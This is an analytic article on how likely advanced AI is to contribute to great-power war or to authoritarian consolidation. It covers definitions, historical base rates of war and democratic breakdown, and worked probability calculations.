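# Great-power war or authoritarian consolidation: how likely AI is to lead to each

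## The two outcomes and what counts as AI causing them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to war between the strongest states, or it could help a ruler or small group take control of a state and keep it. Scholars have long studied great-power war and the survival of autocracies, mostly as separate subjects, and neither has a single agreed definition. Any estimate of which is more likely therefore depends on how many deaths make a conflict a war, what kinds of regime change count, what period is considered, and how much of the outcome is attributed to AI.

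The AI systems of late 2026 are powerful but uneven. In November the American developer Anthropic said that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had started from an empty folder, directed more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents for eight days and produced an operating system that runs on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Progress also seems to have sped up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (its interval runs from 1.3 to 3 times), and thought that AI's own work on AI research probably explained most of the gain, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The systems do less well at everyday professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable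 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Governments still treat such systems as a source of national power, because they could strengthen both the economy and the armed forces. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 makes technological leadership a requirement of national security, as the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV notes in *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would transform geopolitics but is not certain to arrive.

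### When fighting becomes a great-power war

A great power is a state with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against its strongest rivals. Every current list of great powers includes the United States and China, and many also include Russia and India.

Most quantitative research on war uses the definition from the Correlates of War Project, an academic collection of data on armed conflict since 1816. The project, as Sarkees describes it in *The COW Typology of War*, defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months, counting only military deaths. A state takes part if it loses 100 people or puts 1,000 armed personnel into active combat. Both sides have to be fighting, so a massacre of disarmed prisoners does not count as a war, however large it is.

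Great powers can also back opposite sides of somebody else's war without fighting each other. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* applies the participation test to pairs of states. It counts two states as having fought each other within a larger war only if each lost at least 100 people in battles with the other or sent at least 1,000 troops into them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has killed or wounded an estimated one million people, but it is not a great-power war by this test because the United States has supplied weapons, not troops.

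The death threshold greatly affects which events count as great-power conflict. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought deadly skirmishes on their disputed border in 2020 and 2021, so if India counts as a great power, a forecast of "a deadly clash between great powers in the 2020s" has already come true. A naval clash that killed 300 sailors would be far more serious, but it still wouldn't meet the Correlates of War definition of war. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours sets the threshold at 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. Its profile *Great power conflict* puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at about 30%. The profile says an exchange of fire below the threshold could be substantially more likely, and it treats a third world war as much less likely.

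The largest great-power wars are what the political scientist Jack Levy calls general wars, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. The often-repeated figure of two great-power wars per century comes from counts of general wars, but 80,000 Hours uses it as a rate for great-power wars of any size. If anything, this mistake probably makes the historical rate too low, because Levy's count excludes any war between just two great powers.

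Whether a conflict counts as a great-power war depends as much on the list of great powers as on the number of dead. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, with losses far above 1,000, so whether the great powers have kept the peace since 1945 depends on whether China was one of them in 1950. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List* (2024) gives the dates when each state gained and lost major-power status, so readers can at least see which choice was made. Even a fixed rule leaves room for judgement. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014) checked the project's 95 interstate wars against its own criteria and found that more than 30% needed a correction to the war's existence, participants, initiator or outcome.

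The best definition of great-power war for this comparison is direct fighting between the forces of two great powers that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. This threshold is high enough to exclude border incidents, but it doesn't limit the definition to world-ending wars. AI could make the definition more likely to miss a war, because if uncrewed ships and aircraft do most of the fighting, two great powers could settle the fate of a territory by force and lose fewer than 1,000 people.

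### Three events that pass for consolidation

Authoritarian consolidation has no threshold like the 1,000-death line. It generally means that a ruler or small group gains lasting control of a state, and that elections, courts, protest or the army can no longer remove them. At least three different kinds of event fit this description.

**A democracy becomes an autocracy.** Researchers can count these cases, but not precisely. Democratic backsliding, the gradual loss of free elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive, sometimes ends in autocracy and sometimes stops or reverses. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* calls the line between backsliding and an executive coup, in which a head of state makes himself dictator, "blurry and political". Two careful observers can date the same breakdown years apart, which can change whether a forecast with a deadline counts as correct.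 An autocrat whom protesters drive out after three years has not consolidated power, so a strict count also needs a waiting period of perhaps ten years, and cases from the most recent decade can't yet be settled.

**An existing autocracy becomes harder to remove.** The constitution, the ruler and the flag may all stay the same while the ruler's risk of removal falls. A ruler who runs a 5% risk of removal each year has a 28% chance of lasting 25 years. If surveillance and automated policing bring the yearly risk down to 1%, that chance rises to 78%. This change is easy to leave out because it has no specific date, and leaving it out would be a serious omission, since almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections.

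**One regime gains lock-in over much of the world.** Lock-in means a political order so secure that it could last for generations or indefinitely. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives the closest definition of this event, which has three parts: AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that no one can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The actor may be a company or a government. Seizing one state is not enough. 80,000 Hours points out that even the most powerful government today doesn't make all the important decisions, and a successful coup may still leave a regime far from that position. A regime that took power in Washington or Beijing would be closer to it if the country also led in AI. No regime has ever controlled the whole world,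 so this event has no base rate, meaning a record of how often it happened in comparable cases.

A forecaster who gives "AI-enabled authoritarianism" a probability of 20% could mean any of the three. They differ in how often they have happened and how many people they would affect, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, a regime can get better at arresting dissidents without getting any closer to ruling its neighbours.

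### Necessary cause, contributing cause, instrument

If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan in 2035 and both armies used AI to choose targets, that would not by itself mean that AI had caused the war. Saying that AI caused a war can mean three things.

- AI is a *necessary cause* if the war would not have happened without it. One government might attack because it expects the other's AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, and prefers to fight before that day.
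- AI is a *contributing cause* if it made the war more likely alongside other causes. Years of rivalry over chips and models might have soured relations so badly that a collision at sea, which calmer governments would have talked their way out of, ends in shooting.
- AI is a *mere instrument* if the quarrel over the island would have led to war in any case, and the armies simply fought it with the tools of 2035.

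The same distinction applies to coups. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI for work that once needed many human supporters. But small groups have sometimes seized power without AI. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures that 80,000 Hours cites. If plotters with a fleet of drones take over a fragile state, AI may have been only the tool they used. Mature democracies almost never have coups, so if a handful of people seized one with automated forces, AI would be much more likely to be a necessary cause.

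No one can rerun history to settle a single case. Across many possible futures the question becomes easier to state, as a difference between two probabilities over the same period:

AI-attributable probability = P(outcome by year T, with advanced AI) − P(outcome by year T, without advanced AI)

If the chance of a great-power war before 2050 is 30% with advanced AI and would be 24% without it (an invented figure), the AI-attributable probability is 6 percentage points. Cases where AI is only an instrument add nothing to this difference. The result is a net figure. If AI caused wars in ten futures out of a hundred and prevented them in four others, for example through better surveillance of troop movements, the difference would again be 6 points. It would be negative if AI prevented more wars than it caused.

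The formula requires two choices. The first is what "without advanced AI" means. It has to describe a specific world, such as one in which capabilities stay where they were at the end of 2026, rather than a world without computers. The second is the year T, which matters because AI may bring forward an event that would have happened anyway. If AI moves a war from 2055 to 2045, the war counts in full as caused by AI in a forecast to 2050, but not at all in a forecast to 2100.

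### Putting forecasts on one scale

Published estimates cover anything from one year to a century. To compare them, forecasters use the annual hazard *h*, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard stays the same, the probability of at least one occurrence in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

A small annual risk can become a large one over decades. If the risk is constant, the chance of getting through one year without the event, raised to the power *n*, is the chance of getting through *n* years without it. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that the event happens at least once. 80,000 Hours calculates that a 2% annual risk of war would mean about an 80% chance of war over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 (1 − 0.98^77).

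The profile calls this a very simple model, since real hazards are not constant. The assumption seems especially doubtful with AI, because the danger may be concentrated in the years when one side seems about to pull ahead. If the hazard changes, multiplying each year's chance of avoiding the outcome gives the chance of avoiding it over the whole period. Twenty years at 0.5% and five years at 5% give a total risk of 30%, and so does a steady 1.4% for all 25 years. Readers given only the 30% can't tell whether to prepare for a steady risk or for a few especially dangerous years.

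War and consolidation could both happen, or AI could arrive without either, so their probabilities need not sum to one. A government could, for example, lose a war and tighten its control at home. Suppose the chance of war by some date is 30% and the chance of consolidation by then is 20%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 6% and the chance of neither 56%. They are surely not independent, so the actual figures would differ, but all four combinations would remain possible.

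Which outcome is more likely can depend on how authoritarian consolidation is defined. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at 30%. For comparison, take a purely illustrative world of 100 democracies, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking down each year. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that at least one democracy becomes an autocracy within 25 years is 1 − 0.999^2,500, or about 92%, which makes consolidation about three times as likely as war. If consolidation instead means the breakdown of one particular democracy, for example the United States if it had the same hazard, the chance is about 2.5%, and war is about twelve times as likely as consolidation.

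The effect of AI also depends on the definition. If advanced AI doubled every democracy's hazard, the chance of at least one breakdown would rise from 92% to just over 99%, an AI-attributable probability of 7 points. That increase is small because the chance was already close to 100%. Yet the expected number of breakdowns would double, from about two and a half to about five. When at least one breakdown is so likely anyway, the number of breakdowns is a better measure of AI's effect than the chance of at least one.

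## How often great powers have fought

Most estimates of how often great powers fight are based on two lists of past wars: the Correlates of War data and Jack Levy's list of wars involving great powers, which goes back to 1495.

### Two lists of wars

The Correlates of War researchers decided what counted as a state before they looked for wars. Under the rules in *State System Membership*, a state before 1920 needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with Britain and France. The researchers then sorted wars into those between states, those between a state and an outside group, and those between a state and a group within its own borders. Studies of whether war is declining mostly use the first category, which contains 95 wars up to 2007. 80,000 Hours notes that the median war killed 8,000 soldiers but the average is 334,000, because a few wars were enormous. The political scientist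 J. David Singer, using an early version of the data that ran to 1965, counted 50 wars between states and found no long-run trend in their frequency or severity.

The entry rule for states leaves out much of the nineteenth-century world. *After the Hemoclysm* (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel) points out that the inter-state list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. The nineteenth century therefore looks calmer than it was, which hides part of any later decline. *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0* (Noonan and Teorell, 2023) merges several collections to include more non-Western states. The missing states matter less for great-power wars, since every great power easily passed the test for statehood. The maintainer of *cow_war_inter*, a copy of the data for statistical software, also found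 ten cases with a total of exactly 1,000 or 1,001 battle deaths, which suggests that coders sometimes entered the minimum when they had no real figure.

Levy (1994) takes a similar approach in *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*. He counts only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which excludes long conflicts with little fighting. His definition of a great power also requires that other states regard the country as one. Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reprints the full list up to 1975. It has 119 wars involving at least one great power, 64 of which had great powers on both sides.

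The dates when states join the list determine whether some important wars count as great-power wars. Japan joins only in 1905, so its war with Russia in 1904–05 doesn't count. China joins in 1949, so the Korean War does. For the early centuries, researchers have relied heavily on Levy's judgement, though *Warfare, 1500-1816* (Fettweis 2025) codes a separate set of wars that could serve as a check.

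### From a list to a rate

The usual figure of two great-power wars a century gives an annual risk of 2% and an 80% chance of at least one war in 80 years. But that figure counts only the wars Levy classifies as general wars. Counting every war on his list with great powers on both sides gives much higher rates.

| Wars counted | Period | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wars only | about 500 years | 10 | 0.02 |
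| All great-power wars | 1495–1945 | 63 | 0.14 |
| All great-power wars | 1816–1945 | 8 | 0.06 |
| All great-power wars | 1946–2025 | 1 (Korea) | 0.01 |

The last row assumes that no war has qualified since 1975, when the list ends. China's border clashes with India and the Soviet Union were too small to qualify.

For great-power wars of any size, the 1816–1945 rate of 6% a year is a better guide than the usual 2%. At 6%, the chance of at least one war within 80 years is 99%. In the 80 years after 1945 there was one, which began in 1950.

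Great-power wars were becoming rarer long before that. The list has 27 that began in the sixteenth century (including one from 1495), 17 in the seventeenth, 10 in the eighteenth, and 5 each in the nineteenth and twentieth. They also became deadlier. Goldstein finds that they killed around 10,000 soldiers a year before the Thirty Years' War, about 100,000 a year at the peaks of the next two centuries, and about two million a year in the world wars. He suggested that a new era may have begun around 1945, with still fewer great-power wars but shorter and more severe ones. Nuclear weapons and the United Nations can't explain the decline before 1945, because neither existed yet.

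### Luck or a lower risk?

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the name "Long Peace" to the four decades in which the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war. Scholars have argued ever since about whether the risk of such a war fell or the world was lucky.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a real decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He took the frequency of great-power wars from 1495 to 1945 as his baseline and calculated that, if nothing had changed, a stretch of 65 years with only one such war, in Korea, would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller did a similar calculation in *Only the Dead* (2019) and came to the opposite conclusion. He gave each year an independent 2% chance of war and found that seven decades of peace would occur 24% of the time. At that rate, peace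 would have to last about 150 years before its probability fell below 5%, the customary threshold for rejecting a constant risk.

Both men relied mainly on Levy, yet their answers differ by a factor of more than 200, apparently because they counted different wars. The full list has 63 great-power wars in the 451 years to 1945, which implies about nine in 65 years. At that rate, the chance of seeing one or none is about 0.1%, as Pinker says. Braumoeller used the rate for general wars, which implies between one and two in 70 years, so seeing none in that time is not very surprising.

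Neither baseline is ideal. Pinker's includes the sixteenth century, when great powers fought almost constantly, and Braumoeller's leaves out every war between just two great powers. At the 1816–1945 rate, there would be about five great-power wars in 80 years on average, and the chance of one or none would be about 4%. That favours a real decline, but less strongly than the 4% suggests, because the calculation treats each year as independent and these wars came in clusters, which makes long gaps more common. Four of the eight wars in that period began between 1853 and 1870, with gaps of 38 years before them and 43 years after. Still, more than 70 years have passed since the Korean armistice, much longer than either gap.

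Braumoeller tested the Correlates of War data for changes in how often states of all kinds, not only great powers, use force and how deadly their wars become, and checked whether any apparent trend was larger than chance would produce. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found fewer new conflicts after the Cold War but no long-term decline over 200 years. He was more alarmed by escalation. He estimates that a conflict that passes 1,000 battle deaths has a 2% chance of becoming as devastating for the combatants as the First World War. If states go on fighting 50 wars a century, he estimates a 13% chance that one of them in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle.

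These results are weaker evidence for constant risk than they seem. The data understate nineteenth-century violence, which biases the test against finding a decline. Great-power wars are also so rare that a large fall in the risk could go undetected for a century.

Spagat and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by using a different dataset, Project Mars. It covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths in total, and doesn't require the combatants to be recognised states. Before 1951, an average of 1.34 of these wars broke out each year. At that rate, 82 would have started between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If wars start independently at a constant rate, the probability of so few is less than one in 10,000. For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, the corresponding probability is about 3%.

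The study doesn't find good evidence of a slowdown in the raw number of wars in the deadliest quarter, the group most relevant to great powers, although by its own calculations its method would probably miss one. It counts ten wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed in the 151 years to 1950 and four in the 61 years after, which is about one every 15 years in both periods. Adjusting for the growth of the world's population considerably strengthens the case for a decline. That adjustment makes sense for measuring a person's risk of dying in battle, but it is less obviously right for estimating whether the United States and China will fight.

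The result also depends heavily on which period includes the Korean War. Spagat and colleagues date each war by its first year, so Korea, which began in 1950, falls in the violent period before the break. If the break came one year earlier, the later period would have five wars above 100,000 deaths in 62 years and the earlier one nine in 150, so these very large wars would have become slightly more frequent. Spagat and colleagues give a historical reason for their choice, citing scholars such as Robert Jervis, who saw Korea as the turning point of the Cold War. Each side tried to conquer the other's half of the peninsula and failed at terrible cost, and the superpowers afterwards competed with more restraint. But earlier studies had already identified 1950 as a break using largely the same wars, so the very small probabilities probably overstate how surprising the later calm is.

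Overall, the evidence makes it very likely that conventional war has declined and fairly likely that great-power war has too. 80,000 Hours lists four possible causes of the decline in great-power war: nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, trade and international institutions. Democracy can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't fight, since democracies keep the peace mainly with one another. Deterrence seems a better explanation, but luck also helped. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, an American reconnaissance pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, and both sides sent up armed fighters before he found his way out.

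### A worked update

A forecaster who is unsure whether the risk has fallen can give weight to both possibilities. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the annual chance of great-power war is 2%, as the usual reading of history suggests, or that it is now only 0.5%. She then observes 80 years without such a war, leaving Korea aside for now.

The chance of 80 peaceful years is 0.98^80, or about 20%, under the first hypothesis and 0.995^80, or about 67%, under the second. Because she started with equal belief in both, her new belief in the higher rate is its share of the total:

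0.199 / (0.199 + 0.670) ≈ 23%

The chance of a war in the next 30 years is 45% at the higher rate and 14% at the lower one. Weighted by her new beliefs, the forecast is

0.23 × 45% + 0.77 × 14% ≈ 21%

The same calculation would have given 30% before she took the long peace into account. Eighty years of peace therefore lower the estimate by about nine percentage points, which makes them useful but hardly decisive evidence.

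Her starting beliefs affect the forecast about as much as the evidence does. If she had begun with 80% belief in the higher rate, the forecast would be 31%, and with 20% belief it would be 16%. The forecast also depends on which hypotheses she considers. If she added a third hypothesis, a hazard of 0.1%, and gave all three equal belief at the start, the forecast would fall to 12%.

If she counts Korea as a great-power war, she has observed one war in 80 years, which fits an annual hazard of 2% slightly better than one of 0.5%. The probability she gives the higher rate rises to 55%, and her 30-year forecast rises to 31%. But this mixes two definitions, because the 2% rate covers only general wars and Korea was a smaller one. If she uses the broader definition throughout, the historical hazard is about 6%, and one war in 80 years is far fewer than expected at that rate. The probability she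 gives the historical rate then falls to 12%, and her forecast is 22%, almost the same as in the original calculation. A forecast of a little over 20% for the next 30 years is therefore fairly robust, provided that the rate and the observation use the same definition.

### Stephen Clare's two estimates

The researcher Stephen Clare has made the most explicit estimates of this kind. He first estimated the chance of a major great-power war by 2100 using two hypotheses much like those above. One was a constant risk of 2% a year, and the other was a "durable peace" in which the risk had fallen by 80%, to 0.4% a year. Before considering how long the peace had lasted, he favoured constant risk by 65% to 35%. He reversed those odds after accounting for 77 years without a major war, which gave a weighted forecast of a 45% chance of war by 2100. If he had initially given constant risk a probability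 of 80%, the forecast would have been 55%, and with 40% it would have been 35%.

Clare's later estimate, in the 80,000 Hours profile, is a 30% chance of war before 2050, or about one in three. This is his overall judgement after considering forecasts, statistical models and the present state of the world alongside his earlier method, which he says gives 22% for 2050. He considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades. Part of the increase may come from the broader definition, which now includes smaller wars. Part of it comes from conditions that he thinks make the near future more dangerous than an average period, including worse relations between the United States and China, the dispute over Taiwan and competition over AI. He doesn't say how much each adds.

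### Rising powers and the twelve wars out of sixteen

Long-run averages also don't account for China catching up with the United States. The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Destined for War* that such periods are exceptionally dangerous, partly because a ruling power may prefer to fight before its rival grows stronger. He listed 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them (75%) ended in war, a far higher rate than any in the general record.

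The weakness of this figure is how its cases were selected. There is no agreed list of power transitions, and a rivalry that ended in war is much easier to remember than one that faded away. If Allison overlooked eight peaceful transitions, the true rate is 12 in 24, or 50%. If he overlooked 24, it is 30%. 80,000 Hours reports that most other analyses find a smaller effect than his, and that the result depends on the data and on what counts as a transition. Organski and Kugler's *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* is more systematic, compiling measures of national capabilities over a century to study how growth relates to the outbreak of war. Such data let a researcher define a transition before checking which ones led to war.

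Allison's figure also lacks a comparison group. In the sixteenth century great powers fought so often that almost any pair of rivals would eventually have gone to war, whether or not one was overtaking the other. Isolating the effect of rising power would require the rate of war between rivals whose relative strength was stable over the same years. The cases aren't fully independent either, because Allison counts Germany's challenge in Europe and Japan's in the Pacific separately, although both ended in the Second World War. Neither of the two cases from after 1945, the Soviet Union's challenge to the United States and the rise of reunified Germany, led to war.

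Even a perfect sample of 16 cases would give a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 93%. The list also doesn't give a fixed period for the risk. A 75% risk works out to about 4.5% a year over a 30-year transition and about 2.3% a year over 60 years. Allison's cases are a reason to think that the United States and China run a higher risk of war than two great powers with stable shares of power, but they don't justify a 75% forecast.

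### What these rates leave out about AI

All the wars in these data happened without advanced AI, so the rates can at best help to estimate the chance of war if AI stays roughly as it is. That is one of the two numbers needed for an AI-attributable probability, and a little over 20% for 30 years is a reasonable starting point for it. Clare already had AI in mind when he chose 30%, so using his figure as the baseline and then adding an allowance for AI would count part of the danger twice.

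Historical frequencies can't show how much AI changes the risk of great-power war, and the next few years of peace or war will add little evidence. Suppose AI doubled the annual risk from 0.5% to 1%. The chance of a great-power war within 30 years would rise from 14% to 26%, but the chance of getting through the next ten years without one would fall only from 95% to 90%. A forecaster who initially thought the two annual risks equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 49% after ten peaceful years.

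## How often democracies break down and how long autocracies last

Democracies have broken down far more often than great powers have fought. The main datasets contain between 22 and 40 breakdowns from 2000 to 2018, a period in which no great-power war began. The larger number of cases makes the base rate of breakdown easier to estimate, although counting each one requires judging whether the country was still a democracy.

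### How experts score a regime

The most detailed dataset comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 onwards. More than 4,200 experts answer narrow questions, each about one country in one year, such as how heavily the government censors the media. They usually choose from four or five graded answers. A statistical model combines the answers, giving less weight to experts who often contradict their colleagues and adjusting for how strict each expert is. The resulting electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and has five components: suffrage, whether citizens elect their officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression.

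Researchers also use the V-Dem data to sort regimes into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy has them, but they aren't free and fair. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive and protect civil liberties.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the democracies, 31 are liberal, down from 45 in 2009. Of the autocracies, 35 are closed, up from 22 in 2019. Twenty-one countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that they could belong on either side, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

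About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies by this count. That includes almost 1.5 billion people in India. The report's table lists India as an electoral autocracy, but another passage calls it an electoral democracy. If India counted as a democracy, the share would fall to about 56%.

V-Dem calls a country "autocratizing" if it is becoming less democratic, whatever its starting point. A country qualifies if small yearly falls in its electoral democracy score add up to more than 0.1. In 2025, 44 countries were autocratizing and 18 were becoming more democratic. The number of autocratizing countries peaked at 50 in 2021 and has fallen since, partly because some countries, including Russia and Turkey, have stabilised as autocracies.

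Other projects also report a decline. The Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank, classes 56% of the 137 countries in its index as autocracies, the highest share since the index began in 2006, according to El Periódico's *La democracia retrocede en el mundo* (2026). This share is higher than V-Dem's partly because the index leaves out most long-established Western democracies. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, reports in *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) that global freedom fell in 2025 for the 20th year in a row.

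### Whether the experts have become too pessimistic

All three projects rely on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng argue that the experts may have become more pessimistic while democracy itself changed little. They looked for indicators that need little judgement. If leaders were escaping democratic control, ruling parties should be losing elections less often, but they have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. The winners' share of the vote has, if anything, fallen, and leaders have not become more likely to evade term limits. The evidence on press freedom is mixed, because governments have jailed more journalists since the early 2000s but fewer have died for doing their job.

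Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap between these indicators and the experts' scores. The news media have paid more attention to backsliding, and experts who follow the news may have become stricter. Alternatively, leaders may have turned to subtler methods that don't show up in election results. Little and Meng think expert bias explains at least part of the gap.

V-Dem's researchers disagree. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues point out that general pessimism would have to affect most experts' answers to many questions before it moved the index much, and they found no evidence of such a bias. They also criticise the index that Little and Meng built from objective indicators. Among countries that score at least 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral index, the correlation between the two indices is only 0.16,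 so they can hardly be measuring the same thing. But Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter in the same years, V-Dem's model probably couldn't correct for it. Since 2020 V-Dem has asked new experts to rate selected years back to 1900, which should give them a steadier standard. For Freedom House, Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, disputes the suggestion that an American media echo chamber has influenced its analysts.

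*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* combines the two approaches by using observable facts to estimate democracy scores. It finds no change, or at most a modest decline, in the average level of democracy. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know About Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng see considerable agreement about the facts and accept that both explanations may be partly true.

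The figures on election losses are especially relevant to a comparison with war, because a ruler whom voters can still remove has not consolidated power. Given these figures, there was probably no worldwide surge in consolidation up to 2020, when the main election data end. The figures are much weaker evidence about individual countries, because a worldwide average gives India the same weight as Fiji and would barely change if either became an autocracy.

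### The annual risk of breakdown

In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman counts a breakdown whenever a country falls below a dataset's threshold for democracy. He found 22 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 in data from Polity, a project that scores countries from −10 to 10, and 40 in data from V-Dem. Each dataset included roughly 90 democracies in an average year, so the average democracy's annual risk of breakdown was about 1.3% by Polity's definition and 2.3% by V-Dem's. If those rates continued for 30 years, its chance of breaking down at least once would be 32% by Polity's definition and 50% by V-Dem's.

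Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, argues that this rate is neither historically unusual nor surprising. Many countries that became democracies in the late twentieth century were poor and had weak states, which made them likely to fail. He fitted models to data up to 1999 using only income and state capacity, then compared their predictions for 2000 to 2018 with what happened. The model based on Polity data predicts all 22 breakdowns that the data record. The model based on V-Dem data predicts only 19 of 40, and comes close only after he adds economic growth and measures of how fragile each democracy already was. He concludes that the fear of a global slide into autocracy "appears premature". His data end before the most recent declines, though V-Dem's count of democracies has fallen only from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025.

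Countries differ widely from the average. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that democracies with incomes below $1,000 per person lasted about eight years on average. No democracy had fallen with an income above $6,055 per person at 1985 prices, Argentina's level in 1975. Democracies richer than that had survived for a combined 736 years.

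That record doesn't rule out a small risk for rich democracies. At a risk of 0.4% a year, 736 years without a breakdown would occur about 5% of the time. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a post on a personal blog, adds that these years are not independent, since one recession can affect many countries at once. The post argues for an annual risk of 0.2% to 1%. Hungary has since become an exception to the record. V-Dem and Freedom House both date the end of its democracy to 2018, when its income was about $26,000 per person, far above Argentina's in 1975 even after adjusting for inflation.

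Age seems to protect democracies as well. Leaving out foreign occupations, Treisman finds no democracy that failed after more than 52 years. Countries with less than 20 years of democracy and an income below $10,000 per person accounted for 65% of breakdowns in V-Dem's data and 73% in Polity's.

The United States is richer and older than any democracy that has failed. Treisman estimates its annual risk of breakdown at 0.04% with Polity data and 0.07% with V-Dem data. His earlier Polity estimate, published on the political science site Good Authority, was similar, at less than 1 in 3,000 for 2016. With Freedom House data he estimates a risk of 0.6%, but for a less severe event, losing the rating "free".

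These estimates are probably too low for the United States today. They depend on extrapolation, because no democracy with its income and history has ever broken down. They also omit political polarisation, for which Treisman couldn't find a reliable long-run measure. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists four known threats to democracy: polarisation, conflict over who belongs to the political community, high and rising inequality, and the growth of executive power.

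Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy. Among countries in comparable long declines, only three have lost more ground, and each took more than a decade to do so. American elections remain largely unaffected, but V-Dem now counts the country as autocratizing, so its electoral democracy score must have fallen by more than 0.1. In Treisman's V-Dem model, a fall of 0.1 multiplies the annual risk of breakdown by about 3.6. That would raise his annual estimate for the United States from 0.07% to about 0.25%, and the chance of a breakdown within 30 years from 2% to about 7%. This update is rough because the size of the effect was estimated mainly from younger and poorer democracies.

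The table compares the chance that one particular rich democracy breaks down within 30 years with the chance that at least one of ten does, assuming all ten face equal and independent risks.

| Annual risk for each country | One particular country fails | At least one of ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Treisman, United States, V-Dem data) | 2% | 19% |
| 0.2% (Skeptonomics, low end) | 6% | 45% |
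| 1% (Skeptonomics, high end) | 26% | 95% |

An annual risk of around 0.2% seems a reasonable starting point for a rich, old democracy. It fits their long record of survival but allows for a case like Hungary. The risks to the ten countries wouldn't be independent, since a depression or a war could weaken several of them together. For the same average risk, such shared shocks make it less likely that at least one democracy fails and more likely that several do.

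### Coups and takeovers by elected leaders

Treisman classified each breakdown of democracy as a coup if the armed or security forces used or threatened violence to remove an elected government. He called it an incumbent takeover if an elected leader undermined democracy from within, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. In Polity's data, which go back to the early nineteenth century, coups account for 44% of breakdowns and incumbent takeovers for 49%. In Freedom House's data, which begin in 1972, the figures are 23% and 76%.

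Democracies now break down more often through takeovers by elected leaders than through coups, mainly because coups against democracies have become much rarer. The standard list of coups, which Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne published in 2011, contains 457 attempts against governments of all kinds between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Coups were most frequent in the 1960s and declined sharply after the Cold War. They have returned in the Sahel, the region just south of the Sahara, where soldiers have seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2020.

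Coups damage democracy quickly. Since 2000, V-Dem has recorded only six one-year falls in liberal democracy larger than the American one in 2025. Five resulted from military coups, and the sixth from a seizure of power by Tunisia's president. Elected leaders usually take longer to dismantle a democracy. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, and it took eight years to become an electoral autocracy.

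A slow takeover gives opponents time to respond, and some succeed. Brazil and Poland have reversed earlier declines in democracy, and South Korea's democracy survived its president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024. Even where democracy has failed, a leader may remain vulnerable. El Periódico reports that the Bertelsmann Foundation sees recent votes and protests in Hungary and Turkey as evidence that their leaders have lost popularity.

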